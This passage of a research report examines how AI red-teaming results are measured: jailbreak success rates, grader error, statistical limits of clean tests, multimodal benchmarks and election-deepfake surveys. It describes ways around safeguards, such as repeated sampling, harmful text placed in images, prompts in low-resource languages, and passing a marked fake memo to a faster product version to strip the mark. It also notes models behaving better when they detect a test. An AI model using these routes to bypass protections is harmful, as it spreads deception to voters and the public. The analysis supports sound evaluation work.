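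An attack success rate is likewise an estimate of some underlying probability. To say which probability, Chouldechova and colleagues argue, a tester has to specify what counts as success, what range of harmful goals the test prompts represent, and what the attacker knows and can do. Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions:

- **Conceptual coherence:** the underlying probabilities are ones that it makes sense to compare.
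- **Measurement validity:** each rate accurately measures its own probability.

The paper reports that a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2, Meta's text model from 2023, did not meet the first condition. One method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, so the inventors of the first concluded that it was more effective. But their method generated 392 answers to each harmful request, under 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the other method generated a single answer.

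That difference alone could account for a large gap. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a prohibited answer on each try, it has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries.

### One attempt or many

A low success rate per attempt can still give a persistent user a good chance of succeeding. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At Sunburst's rate of 1.09%, a user who makes 64 attempts, which takes an hour or so, has about a 50% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9891^64).

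That calculation assumes that every attempt has the same 1.09% chance and that one result doesn't affect the next. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. The 1.09% is an average over many prompts. At one extreme, the model might always fail on 1.09% of the prompts and never on the rest. Repeating one randomly chosen prompt 64 times would then still have only a 1.09% chance of causing a failure, while trying 64 different prompts would have about a 50% chance.

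Real attackers also learn from refusals, which improves their chances, and companies sometimes suspend accounts, which stops further attempts. So the 50% figure doesn't predict any particular user's chance of success, but it does show why a rate for one attempt can't be compared directly with a rate for many.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much it matters that the chance of success varies from prompt to prompt. They gave Llama 2 models 100 harmful requests and sampled 49 answers to each under every setting. The share of single answers that succeeded stayed around 20% for most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as they made the models' answers more random. The added randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is enough if the attacker gets 49 tries.

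They also checked whether elaborate jailbreaks worked better than simply repeating a request. They took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods and asked each one 50 times with the model's randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 attempts succeeded. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, and many of the others had scored below 60%. The graders weren't identical, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either, but a new attack should have to outperform repetition before anyone calls it sophisticated.

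Developers can use the formula in reverse to estimate the success rate per attempt, which makes published rates easier to compare. If attempts are independent, Gray Swan's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts to hijack the agent would succeed, corresponds to about 0.6% per attempt, and White Circle's 13% with three attempts corresponds to about 4.5%. These conversions are rough, for the reasons above. Testers would do better to publish success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts, which requires no assumption about independence.

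### Prompts that aren't harmful and graders that make mistakes

A failure rate may also not measure what it is supposed to. The 160 requests in that earlier comparison were meant to break AI companies' rules, and models complied with 31 to 52% of them without any jailbreak. But one request asked how the subscription model of adult websites works, which a model can explain without breaking any reasonable rule. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one whose answer would clearly break it, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly fine.

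Including harmless requests in a test inflates the failure rate and can also reward needless refusals. A model that refuses to explain subscriptions will score better on such a test, although the same refusal would count as a failure on a test of over-refusal.

Grader error is harder to spot. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs break the rules, and the grader catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, the grader flags 90 of the 100 that break the rules and 198 of the 9,900 acceptable ones. About 69% of its 288 flags are therefore false.

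The measured failure rate is therefore 2.9%, nearly three times the true one. The grader's errors also make improvements look smaller. If the developer halved the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate would fall only to 2.4%, because most of the flags are false. A developer that knows the grader's two error rates can correct for this by subtracting 2 percentage points from the measured rate and dividing the result by 88% (90% minus 2%). That recovers the true 1%, but only if the error rates are accurate and apply to the model being tested.

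Published failure rates may not be comparable, because a grader can make different kinds of errors on different models. In a hypothetical case from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both break the rules half the time, and the grader judges 80% of each model's outputs correctly. But it tends to miss violations by the first model and raise false alarms about the second. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, so the second model looks much worse even though the true rates are the same.

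Researchers testing Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, found that their graders often mistook its distinctive way of responding safely for compliance, an error they rarely saw with other models. Attacks that confuse a model into rambling can also produce answers that graders misread as harmful, which makes the attack look more effective than it is. Testers should therefore check a sample of the grader's decisions for each model and each kind of attack, rather than rely on an overall accuracy figure.

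Taking the consensus of ten judgements, as OpenAI did for Images 2.0, should remove a lot of random error, but if the grader consistently misclassifies a symbol or a cultural reference, it will probably make the same mistake all ten times. The grader passed 2,427 images as acceptable. If it was wrong about 1% of them, another 24 images were prohibited. If the filters had missed those too, 51 prohibited images would have reached users, not 27.

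Chouldechova and colleagues object to using a failure rate as a measurement when nobody designed it to be one. They explicitly exempt red-teaming that aims only to find failures.

### How much a clean result can prove

A test that finds no failures doesn't rule out rare ones. If 3,000 randomly chosen cases produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1% at 95% confidence (three divided by the number of cases, as in the park-bench example). If those cases were a random sample of the 4 billion images people make each week, 0.1% would be 4 million images a week.

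In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) of APIsec Research Labs asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur compares the hypothesis that the model has a worrying failure rate with the hypothesis that it has an acceptable one, which in most of the examples is half as high. A clean result is more likely if the rate is acceptable, so it lowers the odds that the rate is worrying. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the result's probability under the worrying hypothesis to its probability under the acceptable one.

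Suppose the worrying failure rate is 1%, the acceptable rate is 0.5%, and a tester runs 520 prompts, the size of a widely used text benchmark called AdvBench. A model with the worrying rate would pass all 520 about 0.5% of the time, and a model with the acceptable rate about 7.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.07. If the model passes every prompt, a tester who began with even odds should lower the probability that it has the worrying rate from 50% to about 7%.

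The same clean result is much less informative if the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. The models would pass 59% and 77% of the time, a ratio of 0.77, so the tester's 50% probability that the model has the higher rate would fall only to 44%. The closeness of the two rates is only part of the reason, because the ratio would still be 0.59 if the 0.1% model were compared with one that never fails.

"Evidential ceiling" is Kaur's term for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds under a given testing budget. The most reassuring result a fixed set of prompts can produce is no failures, so the number of prompts sets the ceiling, and reanalysing the same results can't raise it. The table gives Kaur's figures for how many independent prompts a model must pass without a failure.

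| Worrying failure rate | Prompts needed to halve the odds | Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold | Chance that such a model passes 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 99.5% |

How much the odds need to shift depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a tester who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe should want those odds to fall a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean prompts when the worrying rate is 1%, and more than 92,000 when it is 0.01%.

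Kaur takes 100,000 independent tests as the most that anyone could feasibly run. With that many tests, a clean result can't halve the odds if the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, so a developer would need some other kind of evidence. That limit is an assumption, and a company whose customers make half a billion images a day could presumably generate a million for testing. But the grader's errors would then become the obstacle. If it wrongly flagged one harmless image in a thousand, a million harmless images would produce 1,000 false alarms, and people would have to look through them to find any real failure.

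A more sensitive scoring rule that counts near-misses can reduce the number of prompts a test needs, if near-misses are more common than the worst outputs. The result then supports a claim about near-misses rather than the worst outputs.

Kaur is more positive about benchmarks than this may suggest, and points out that when the worrying rate is 1%, no failures in 520 prompts is 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. The comparison is odd, though, because both results favour the acceptable model. The worrying model would fail about five times on average and the acceptable one between two and three times, so a single failure is fewer than either would typically produce. When the worrying rate is below about 0.13%, a single failure is the stronger evidence, and it counts against the model.

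### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied this reasoning to eight existing test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of completing a 299-prompt test without a failure, and seven of the suites are at least that large. Reaching the same threshold for a 0.1% failure rate takes nearly 3,000 prompts, more than any of the suites has.

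Comparing two models' failure rates is harder than setting a limit on one model's rate. Kaur simulated one model with a 1% failure rate and another with a 0.5% rate, and calculated how often each suite would detect the difference. The chance ranged from 15% for the smallest suite to 59% for the largest, and was 23% for AdvBench. To reach the conventional 80%, a tester would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. OpenAI gave Images 2.5 and Images 2.0 the same prompts, which makes a difference easier to detect, but it was looking for a smaller relative change than a halving.

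The audit compares the suites' sizes, not their quality. One of the eight suites measures over-refusal and another consists of multiple-choice questions, so they don't all measure the same kind of failure. Kaur assumed the failure rates instead of observing them. Other assumptions would change the exact percentages, but probably not the main finding that these suites are adequate for common failures and far too small for rare ones.

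The kind of prompts in a test matters as well as its size. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with about 9,000 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This doesn't show that the benchmark prompts are unlike real attacks, because most of the real queries were ordinary and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with. But a test that finds no failures with one kind of request gives no upper limit on the failure rate for another kind, unless there is reason to think the two rates are related.

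Prompts in a test also tend to resemble one another because people write them from templates, and a model that handles one version will often handle the rest. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family of similar prompts and ρ is how strongly their results are correlated. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

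Something similar applies to Images 2.0 in thinking mode, where OpenAI got its 6,944 images by running the same 3,112 prompts more than once because the first run had produced so few violations. If results for the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, which is a guess, the 6,944 images would give about as much information as 4,300 independent ones. Repeating prompts was a sensible way to find more violations for testing the filters, but it added less information about how the model handles new requests than new prompts would have.

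### What a failed attack by a red team is worth

Kaur extends the argument from fixed prompts to red-teaming, with a more encouraging result. Suppose a red team would break a worrying model in 90% of its campaigns and an acceptable model in only 10%. A failed campaign against a new model would then cut the odds that the model is worrying ninefold. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence when the worrying failure rate is 0.1%. The red team's success rates are invented, but they show how a good team could provide more evidence than a very large benchmark.

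A high success rate isn't enough to make a team's results informative, though. If the team breaks 90% of worrying models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign lowers the odds that a model is worrying by only a third. A team that breaks both kinds equally often provides no evidence either way. Developers typically publish only how often an attack succeeded, not how often it would have succeeded against a model they considered safe.

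Prompt counts can also overstate the number of independent tests. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because the messages aren't independent. To get a second trial, another tester has to start afresh. By this standard, Gray Swan's 193,309 turns contain far fewer independent tests, and a developer that reported "10,000 red-team prompts without a failure" might have run only 50 trials.

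A developer can check how good a red team is by giving it a model with a known weakness and seeing whether the team finds it. Developers often have such a model, since an early version without safety training is good enough for many purposes. Kaur says almost none of them report the result. But a model may behave better when it detects a test, so a team that finds the weakness in the known bad model may still miss it in the new one.

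### What developers could report

The fairest comparisons test each model on the same prompts, with the same number of attempts and a grader that has been checked separately on each model. The Images 2.5 card does use the same prompts across models. OpenAI also rightly limits its findings to the prompts and safeguards it tested, but readers can't allow for grader error without knowing how often the automated labels are wrong.

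In a preliminary review of nine public safety documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and tests for a yes-or-no measure of harm. The Images 2.0 card gives both numbers, but the Images 2.5 card gives only percentages, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o in 2024. Publishing the counts would take the company almost no effort, and readers wouldn't have to work out from the decimals that a perfect score on extremism may be based on 39 prompts.

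## What do systematic surveys of multimodal weaknesses cover, and what have they found?

A model that rarely fails on written English questions about photos may still fail often on spoken Polish requests, so anyone designing a vulnerability survey has to decide which kinds of request to test.

### How large a complete survey would be

Imagine a product with five combinations of input and output:

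- a picture and a written question in, text out
- a written description in, a picture out
- a picture and an instruction in, an edited picture out
- speech in, speech out
- a written description in, a video out

Its developer worries about 12 types of harm and supports 20 languages. The product has four features that might change how the model behaves: a fast mode, a slower reasoning mode, web browsing, and memory of past conversations. Multiplying these (5 × 12 × 20 × 4) gives 4,800 combinations. If 300 tests of one combination produced no failures, that would suggest a failure rate below about 1%. Running 300 tests on every combination would take 1.44 million tests.

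Sending that many requests is feasible. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), MIT researchers asked 12 models more than 12,000 written questions almost every day from July to November 2024. They collected over 16 million responses (Kulp, 2025), 11 times the size of this grid.

Judging the outputs is harder. A person who spent one minute on each of the 1.44 million would need 24,000 hours, or roughly 12 years of full-time work, and some videos and conversations last longer than a minute. An automated grader would be much faster, but people would have to check its accuracy in every language and for every kind of output. The developer would have to repeat all of this for each new version.

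The developer can immediately drop some cells that make no sense, such as a still picture imitating someone's voice. For the rest, it can test a sample. One case per cell takes only 4,800 tests, and if the product fails 2% of them, the developer knows its average failure rate across the grid to within about 0.4 percentage points. The developer also has 240 cases in each language and 400 for each type of harm, enough to notice if the product does far worse in one language than in the others.

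But testers learn very little about a cell from a single case. If the model fails a fifth of the time when someone asks about self-harm in spoken Slovenian with the memory feature on, a single test will miss the problem four times out of five.

Software testers often compromise by using pairwise testing, in which every pair of options appears together at least once. Here that takes 240 cells, one for each pairing of a harm with a language, with the other options rotated through them. At 300 cases per cell, the survey needs 72,000 tests, 5% of the original number. It would probably find a type of harm that the model handles badly in Slovenian, but it could miss one that the model handles badly only in spoken Slovenian, because that weakness depends on three options at once (the harm, the language and the use of speech).

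The developer can also put most of the tests where a failure would be especially harmful or likely. The table shows one way to do this.

| Priority | Cells | Cases per cell | Total tests | Failure rate still possible after a clean result in one cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 300 | 120,000 | About 1% |
| Medium | 1,600 | 30 | 48,000 | About 10% |
| Low | 2,800 | 3 | 8,400 | About 63% |

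This plan needs 176,400 tests, about an eighth of the full number. Its weakness is that someone has to predict which cells matter, and a company can get this wrong when planning a survey, just as it can when planning a red-teaming exercise. That is a good reason to keep a few tests in the low-priority cells, where even one failure would justify a closer look, and to publish the plan so that readers can see that 2,800 cells received almost no testing.

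Even the full grid would cover only the 12 harms that the developer had listed.

### What the main benchmarks include

Most existing tests cover a small part of such a grid. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, observed that most public benchmarks and red-teaming toolkits still focused on text, although models had accepted images for years.

Two early exceptions date from the time of GPT-4V. *Red Teaming Visual Language Models* (2024) introduced ten types of task in four categories: faithfulness to the picture, privacy, safety and fairness. Its questions are fixed, so running them is systematic evaluation rather than red-teaming, despite the paper's title. MM-SafetyBench has 5,040 pairs of pictures and questions covering 13 scenarios. It pairs each harmful question with three kinds of picture in turn: one that shows the subject, one that spells out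 the key words, and one that does both. Evaluators can then see which kind weakens a model's refusals most.

Both sets use still images and written questions. Their published results are out of date because hardly anyone still uses the models tested, but the three-way design of MM-SafetyBench remains useful.

Stanford's HELM project runs many models through the same procedure and scores several qualities separately. Its 2024 version for vision-language models covers nine, including safety, bias, fairness and toxicity. A 2025 version does something similar for models that take audio. This breadth helps buyers compare models, but a single safety score can hide large differences between types of harm.

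MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, released an early version of a jailbreak benchmark in October 2025 for models that take text alone and models that take text with an image. The benchmark tests each model with and without jailbreaks and reports how far the safety score falls. This distinguishes models that are easy to jailbreak from models that already answer harmful questions when asked directly.

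The Multimodal Safety Test Suite (Röttger et al., 2025) covers more types of harm. Each prompt pairs a picture with text that becomes unsafe only in combination with it. The suite has 400 prompts in 40 categories, translated into ten languages, so each category has ten prompts per language. A model could pass all ten and still have a true failure rate of about 26% in that category, so the suite is better at finding categories where a model fails often than at showing that any category is safe.

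Röttger and colleagues also found that some models were "safe by accident", giving no harmful answer only because they hadn't understood the picture. A low failure rate from such a model is not very reassuring, since its successor may understand the picture and still not refuse.

*Lingua-SafetyBench*, *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* and *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, the 2026 test sets described earlier, together cover several languages, image editing and groups of images, but not video. Stanford's audio version of HELM covers speech. The tests of long conversations and agents described so far have come mainly from developers and from competitions such as Gray Swan's.

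Benchmarks also tend to test models through a programming interface. Campaign groups and journalists more often test the consumer app, with its filters on, though usually with far fewer prompts.

### Do pictures make attacks more effective?

In May and June 2025, Ford and her colleagues at Appen, a company that sells AI training data and testing services, tested four models. They expected attacks to succeed more often on models that accept pictures, which give an attacker another way to make a request.

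Appen recruited 26 experienced red teamers, who wrote 363 prompts that combined text with a picture and a text-only equivalent of each, making 726 in all. The prompts sought help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. The red teamers could use three strategies:

- put harmful text inside a picture
- pair harmful text with a harmless picture
- pair a harmful picture with a harmless or ambiguous caption

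Appen sent every prompt to all four models and collected 2,904 responses. Seventeen raters judged the responses on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", without knowing which model a response came from or whether the prompt had included a picture. Some raters had also written prompts, so Appen discarded their ratings of responses to prompts they had written. The table shows the attack success rates.

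| Model | Prompts with a picture | Text-only prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7% | 14% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 64% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 45% | 32% |
| All four | 31% | 35% |

Unexpectedly, text-only prompts were slightly more effective overall than prompts with pictures, and the difference was statistically significant. But the difference nearly disappears without GPT-4o, because the rates for the other three models are about 38% with pictures and 37% without. Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus was clearly more vulnerable to prompts with pictures.

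The rate of harmful responses varied much more between models than between formats. Mistral's Pixtral 12B gave harmful responses several times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.5 in both formats.

The rates also count fairly mild failures. Ford and colleagues describe the attack success rate as the share of prompts that drew a harmful response, but their figures match the share of individual ratings above the lowest point on the scale. That includes "mildly harmful" ratings, which the scale defines as minor or negligible. Excluding these lowers the overall rates to 24% for prompts with pictures and 29% for text-only prompts, so text-only prompts still have the higher success rate.

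Raters agreed well overall, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but only 0.53 on Claude's answers. More than half of the disagreements about Claude were over whether an answer was a complete refusal or a harmless reply, so they cast little doubt on its low rate of harm.

Appen has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need more multimodal testing. The paper's main result doesn't obviously serve that interest, since a finding that pictures were especially dangerous would have given companies more reason to buy such testing. The interest matters more when judging the paper's recommendations, which call for wider use of tests like Appen's.

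Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, found the opposite for images. They translated adversarial prompts into seven languages and presented them as plain text or as images of the text, with and without a jailbreak, for 28 combinations of language and format. Showing the text as an image raised the attack success rate and reduced refusals, particularly in languages with less training data, such as Slovenian, Czech and Valencian.

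Both results could easily be correct, because the experiments used images differently. Derner and Batistič put the same words into an image, so they measured the effect of changing a request's format. Appen's result combines that technique with two others. Suppose putting text in an image raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, while the other two each lowered it by 11. If red teamers used all three equally often, the average would fall by 4 points, roughly what Appen found. Separate success rates for the three techniques would show whether something like this happened.

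Some of Appen's pictures may also have made a model more cautious, because an obviously harmful picture with an ambiguous caption gives the model an extra reason to refuse. The text-only version of such a prompt may have lost some of the meaning the picture supplied, so the two versions weren't necessarily equivalent.

Language could be another reason. Appen's prompts were all in American English, while Derner and Batistič found the largest effect in languages with less training data. The effect is therefore probably fairly weak in an English-only test.

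The studies also tested different models. In Appen's tests, GPT-4o was more vulnerable to text-only prompts and Qwen VL Plus to prompts with pictures, so the conclusion about which kind of prompt is more dangerous depends on the models a study includes. Röttger and colleagues found that the models they tested were safer with text-only prompts than with multimodal ones, which is closer to the result in *Beyond Words* than to Appen's average.

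A better experiment would write each request in several languages and give every model each version in four formats: plain text, text in an image, text with a related harmless picture, and text with a related harmful picture. Until someone does this on current models, the safest conclusion is that putting words in an image can weaken a model's protections, but adding a picture doesn't always do so. Developers need to test both formats on each model.

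### Do newer models fail less often?

Repeating a survey makes it more useful. In a second phase, reported in 2026, Appen gave the same 726 prompts to the successors of the four models it had tested. Twelve raters judged the 2,904 new responses.

| Models | With a picture | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 8% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% → 19% | 14% → 20% |
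| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 61% → 50% | 64% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 45% → 35% | 32% → 34% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became more vulnerable overall, while Mistral's and Alibaba's became somewhat less vulnerable. Claude was still the safest family and Pixtral the least safe. GPT-4o's large gap between formats disappeared in GPT-5, mainly because GPT-5 handled prompts with pictures much worse than GPT-4o did.

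Appen has published different versions of the starting figures. Its first account put GPT-4o's rate for text-only prompts at 30%, but its later account also gives that rate as 4.3%. OpenAI's newer model was slightly better at resisting text-only attacks if 30% is right, but much worse if 4.3% is right. Both versions show the rise for prompts with pictures (from 7 or 8% to 27%) and Claude's increase. Qwen's improvement on pictures is less certain, because the later account gives the older model a rate of 36%, almost the same as its successor's 35%.

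The way Appen developed the prompts makes the increases more striking. When one of the original models refused, the red teamer could revise the prompt and try again, so the final prompts are partly tailored to those four models. They would probably work less well on other models, even if those were no safer. This makes a fall in the success rate weak evidence of better safety training, but it can't explain a rise.

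The drop in refusals is a more likely explanation. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused outright much less often than the models they replaced, which may have made them more useful to people with legitimate questions. Appen didn't include a set of permitted requests, so its results show the harm from fewer refusals but not the benefit. The harm rates alone don't show whether a developer made a reasonable trade-off or simply weakened its protections.

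The second phase has the same gaps as the first. It covered only three types of harm, American English, still images and single exchanges, and the models it tested are no longer the latest. It shows, as did GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score for gory content, that a good result for one release may not carry over to the next. It does not establish that GPT-6 is less safe than GPT-5, or that safety generally declines.

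### Fake election pictures in 2024

In a small survey of complete products, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) tried to generate fake election pictures with Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. It used 40 prompts about that year's US presidential election. Half were requests for pictures of Donald Trump or Joe Biden in compromising situations, and the rest were for false evidence of election fraud or voter intimidation.

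Researchers began with a straightforward version of each prompt and then tried to reword it to get around the tool's protections. They counted an image as a failure if it matched the basic intention of the prompt and at least two of three researchers agreed that it looked realistic and could mislead people. The tools failed in 41% of the 160 test runs.

| Tool | All prompts | Prompts about voting |
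|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator | 38% | 75% |
| DreamStudio | 35% | 40% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 28% | 55% |

The overall figures don't show how much the results differed by topic. ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked every picture of a candidate but often produced misleading pictures about voting. Both would have scored perfectly on a survey limited to candidates, even though Image Creator was the worst of the four tools on voting.

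With 40 prompts per tool, the ranking is also imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are about 50 to 78% for Midjourney and 16 to 43% for ChatGPT Plus, so Midjourney was probably worse. The differences between the other three tools could easily be due to chance.

DreamStudio's score is misleading for another reason. It rarely refused a request, but it scored fairly well because researchers judged many of its pictures too unrealistic to fool anyone. As with the models that were safe by accident, its safety came from limited ability and would disappear once its pictures improved.

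A better survey would record whether a tool refused, changed the request, produced a poor fake or produced a convincing one. Evaluators who repeated the survey could then tell whether a higher failure rate came from weaker protections or better image generation.

### The Brennan Center's two rounds in 2026

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, ran a broader study before the 2026 midterm elections. It first checked whether six chatbots would endorse common falsehoods about elections, such as claims of rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. The chatbots consistently rejected these claims, even under pressure, but made some factual mistakes.

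The chatbots and image tools were much less careful about creating false evidence. The Brennan Center started with the same recurring falsehoods and asked chatbots to write 100 test prompts that would work in any tool. Most refused because this would help spread disinformation, but Grok wrote them, study co-author Lawrence Norden told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. A survey of each product in isolation would not have revealed that one company's chatbot would supply prompts for testing other companies' products.

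Every tool produced at least some convincing fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a government memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. Norden also found that the tools sometimes added persuasive details that nobody had requested, such as government seals.

This contrast between text and pictures suggests that a company can't infer how its image tools will behave from how well its chatbot rejects false claims. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because rejecting a false claim is a different task from refusing to illustrate it.

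The Brennan Center ran its image prompts again in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) found that only one of the six companies, OpenAI, had made real safety improvements. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that ChatGPT occasionally produced realistic fakes in the spring but consistently responded with cartoons in October.

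Convincing fakes had become easier to create with two companies' tools. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that the other three tools changed little, and that Gemini's pictures had become more realistic but still carried an invisible watermark.

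The headline "More willing than ever" therefore somewhat overstates what the retest found. Two of the six tools had got worse, and Gemini's changes affect how convincing its fakes look rather than how readily it makes them. The lack of a visible watermark still matters, because a voter scrolling through social media can't see an invisible one.

Ahmed describes the changes with examples rather than failure rates, so their size is hard to judge. Meta AI's fake order shows why. A tool that refuses a request half the time has a one-in-four chance of refusing once in April and complying once in October, even if nobody has changed it. Ten attempts in each round would give much better evidence, because ten refusals followed by ten fakes would almost certainly mean that the tool had changed.

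ChatGPT's improvement is easier to believe because it appeared across the election fraud prompts and in two versions of the product. In the first round, a slower version that reasoned before answering would make a fake Homeland Security memo only if it could mark the memo as fictional, and it refused to remove the mark. The researchers then gave the marked memo to the fast version, which removed the mark on request. By October, the fast version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused entirely.

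Testing either version alone would have missed how easily a user could combine them. The slower version was fairly cautious, and the fast one only had to edit an existing picture. Product features therefore belong in the grid, and some weaknesses appear only when a user moves between cells.

The same thing can happen across different companies' tools. When the researchers asked Runway, an AI video and image tool, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. They then gave the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back. A grader who looked only at Runway's output might have counted it as a success for Runway's protections, even though Runway had produced most of the fake image.

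The Brennan Center also asked chatbots whether the fake content was authentic, and most got it wrong, even about pictures they had generated themselves. In August, a California law began requiring companies to include information about a picture's origin. Norden told Hendrix that in a further test after the law took effect, Gemini was the only chatbot that read this information and did better at recognising AI pictures. A survey should score recognising fakes and refusing to make them separately, because they are different abilities.

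### Why OpenAI could improve and still fail 80% of the time

A few days after the Brennan Center published its retest, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported a much worse result for OpenAI. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases.

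This doesn't necessarily contradict the Brennan Center. Its examples concern ballots, official documents and the voting process, whereas NewsGuard tested claims about candidates, and OpenAI might have strengthened its protections for only one of these topics. The two groups may also have tested different versions of the product, and a picture that supports a false claim doesn't have to be as realistic as the fakes that worried the Brennan Center.

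If the difference is real, OpenAI's weakness has changed since 2024. That year, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that ChatGPT Plus blocked every candidate picture but failed on 55% of prompts about voting. The 2026 results suggest almost the reverse. Three tests with different prompts can't establish that change, but the 2024 report lists its prompts, so someone could easily check by replacing the candidates' names with current ones and running the prompts on today's products under the original scoring rule.

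Checking more often would also help. The Brennan Center's two rounds were about six months apart, so they can't show when Meta AI's behaviour changed or whether it changed more than once. The MIT researchers' almost daily questioning in 2024 could track such changes in text models. A weekly survey of pictures could be much smaller. Running 100 prompts ten times each on six generators would produce 6,000 pictures, which one person could judge in 50 hours at 30 seconds each.

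## What do standards and laws require of red-teaming?

No law in the EU, California, New York or Illinois requires a large AI company to run a weekly survey of its image generator, though such a company could easily afford one. Most of the detailed advice on red-teaming is voluntary. The binding rules mostly let developers decide how to test, and the strictest apply only to very large models and very serious harms.

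The important questions about each standard or law are who has to test, what the tests must cover, what the developer must report, and whether anyone independent checks the work. Whether it names images, audio and video also matters, because a developer could satisfy a rule written with chatbots in mind without testing images.

### What voluntary guidance recommends

The newest guide is OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which came out on 20 October. OWASP is a non-profit foundation that works on software security. Its manual covers models, applications, agents and "multimodal interfaces", and divides an exercise into eight phases:

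1. planning
2. reconnaissance, or learning how the system behaves and what protects it
3. mapping every point where an attacker could reach or influence the system
4. exploitation, meaning the attacks themselves
5. persistence, which tests whether an attack's effects outlast a single chat
6. impact assessment
7. reporting
8. remediation

In July, NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described a draft whose exploitation phase included attacks hidden in images and audio. The emphasis is on security, so some phases suit an agent better than an image generator. For example, corrupting an agent's memory to exploit it later is an attack that doesn't apply to a model that keeps nothing between requests.

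The draft's scoring methods would clear up some of the confusion over published failure rates. They include the grader's false-positive rate and pass@k, which here means the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so readers could see whether an attacker had one try or 392. Testers also turn successful attacks into tests that the developer reruns after later changes, much like keeping Mindgard's prompt and its variations. The results go to the company's executives, engineers and compliance staff. NeuralTrust isn't a neutral judge of the manual, because it sells AI security and one of its own jailbreaks appears in the appendix, but these recommendations are sensible.

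NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) applies the agency's general advice on managing AI risk to systems that generate text, images, audio and video. It lists 12 risks, including abusive imagery such as sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images of adults. NIST suggests red-teaming alongside other kinds of testing, and recommends including people who know the setting where the product will be used. It also advises developers to verify that the testers aren't building the same model. This is a weak form of independence, since a colleague from another team would qualify.

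NIST's later testing work has mostly concerned text. Its 2025 pilot tested written conversations with applications such as the meal planner, and a draft guide from January 2026 covers automated benchmarks for language models.

In its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), the Japan AI Safety Institute advises companies to involve specialists in the product's field, such as doctors and pharmacists for a medical product, whether they use their own red team or hire a third party. Exhaustive testing is impractical, so the institute tells companies to concentrate on the risks that matter most for their product. They should decide beforehand what counts as a successful attack and how many times to repeat each attack, because the same input can produce different outputs.

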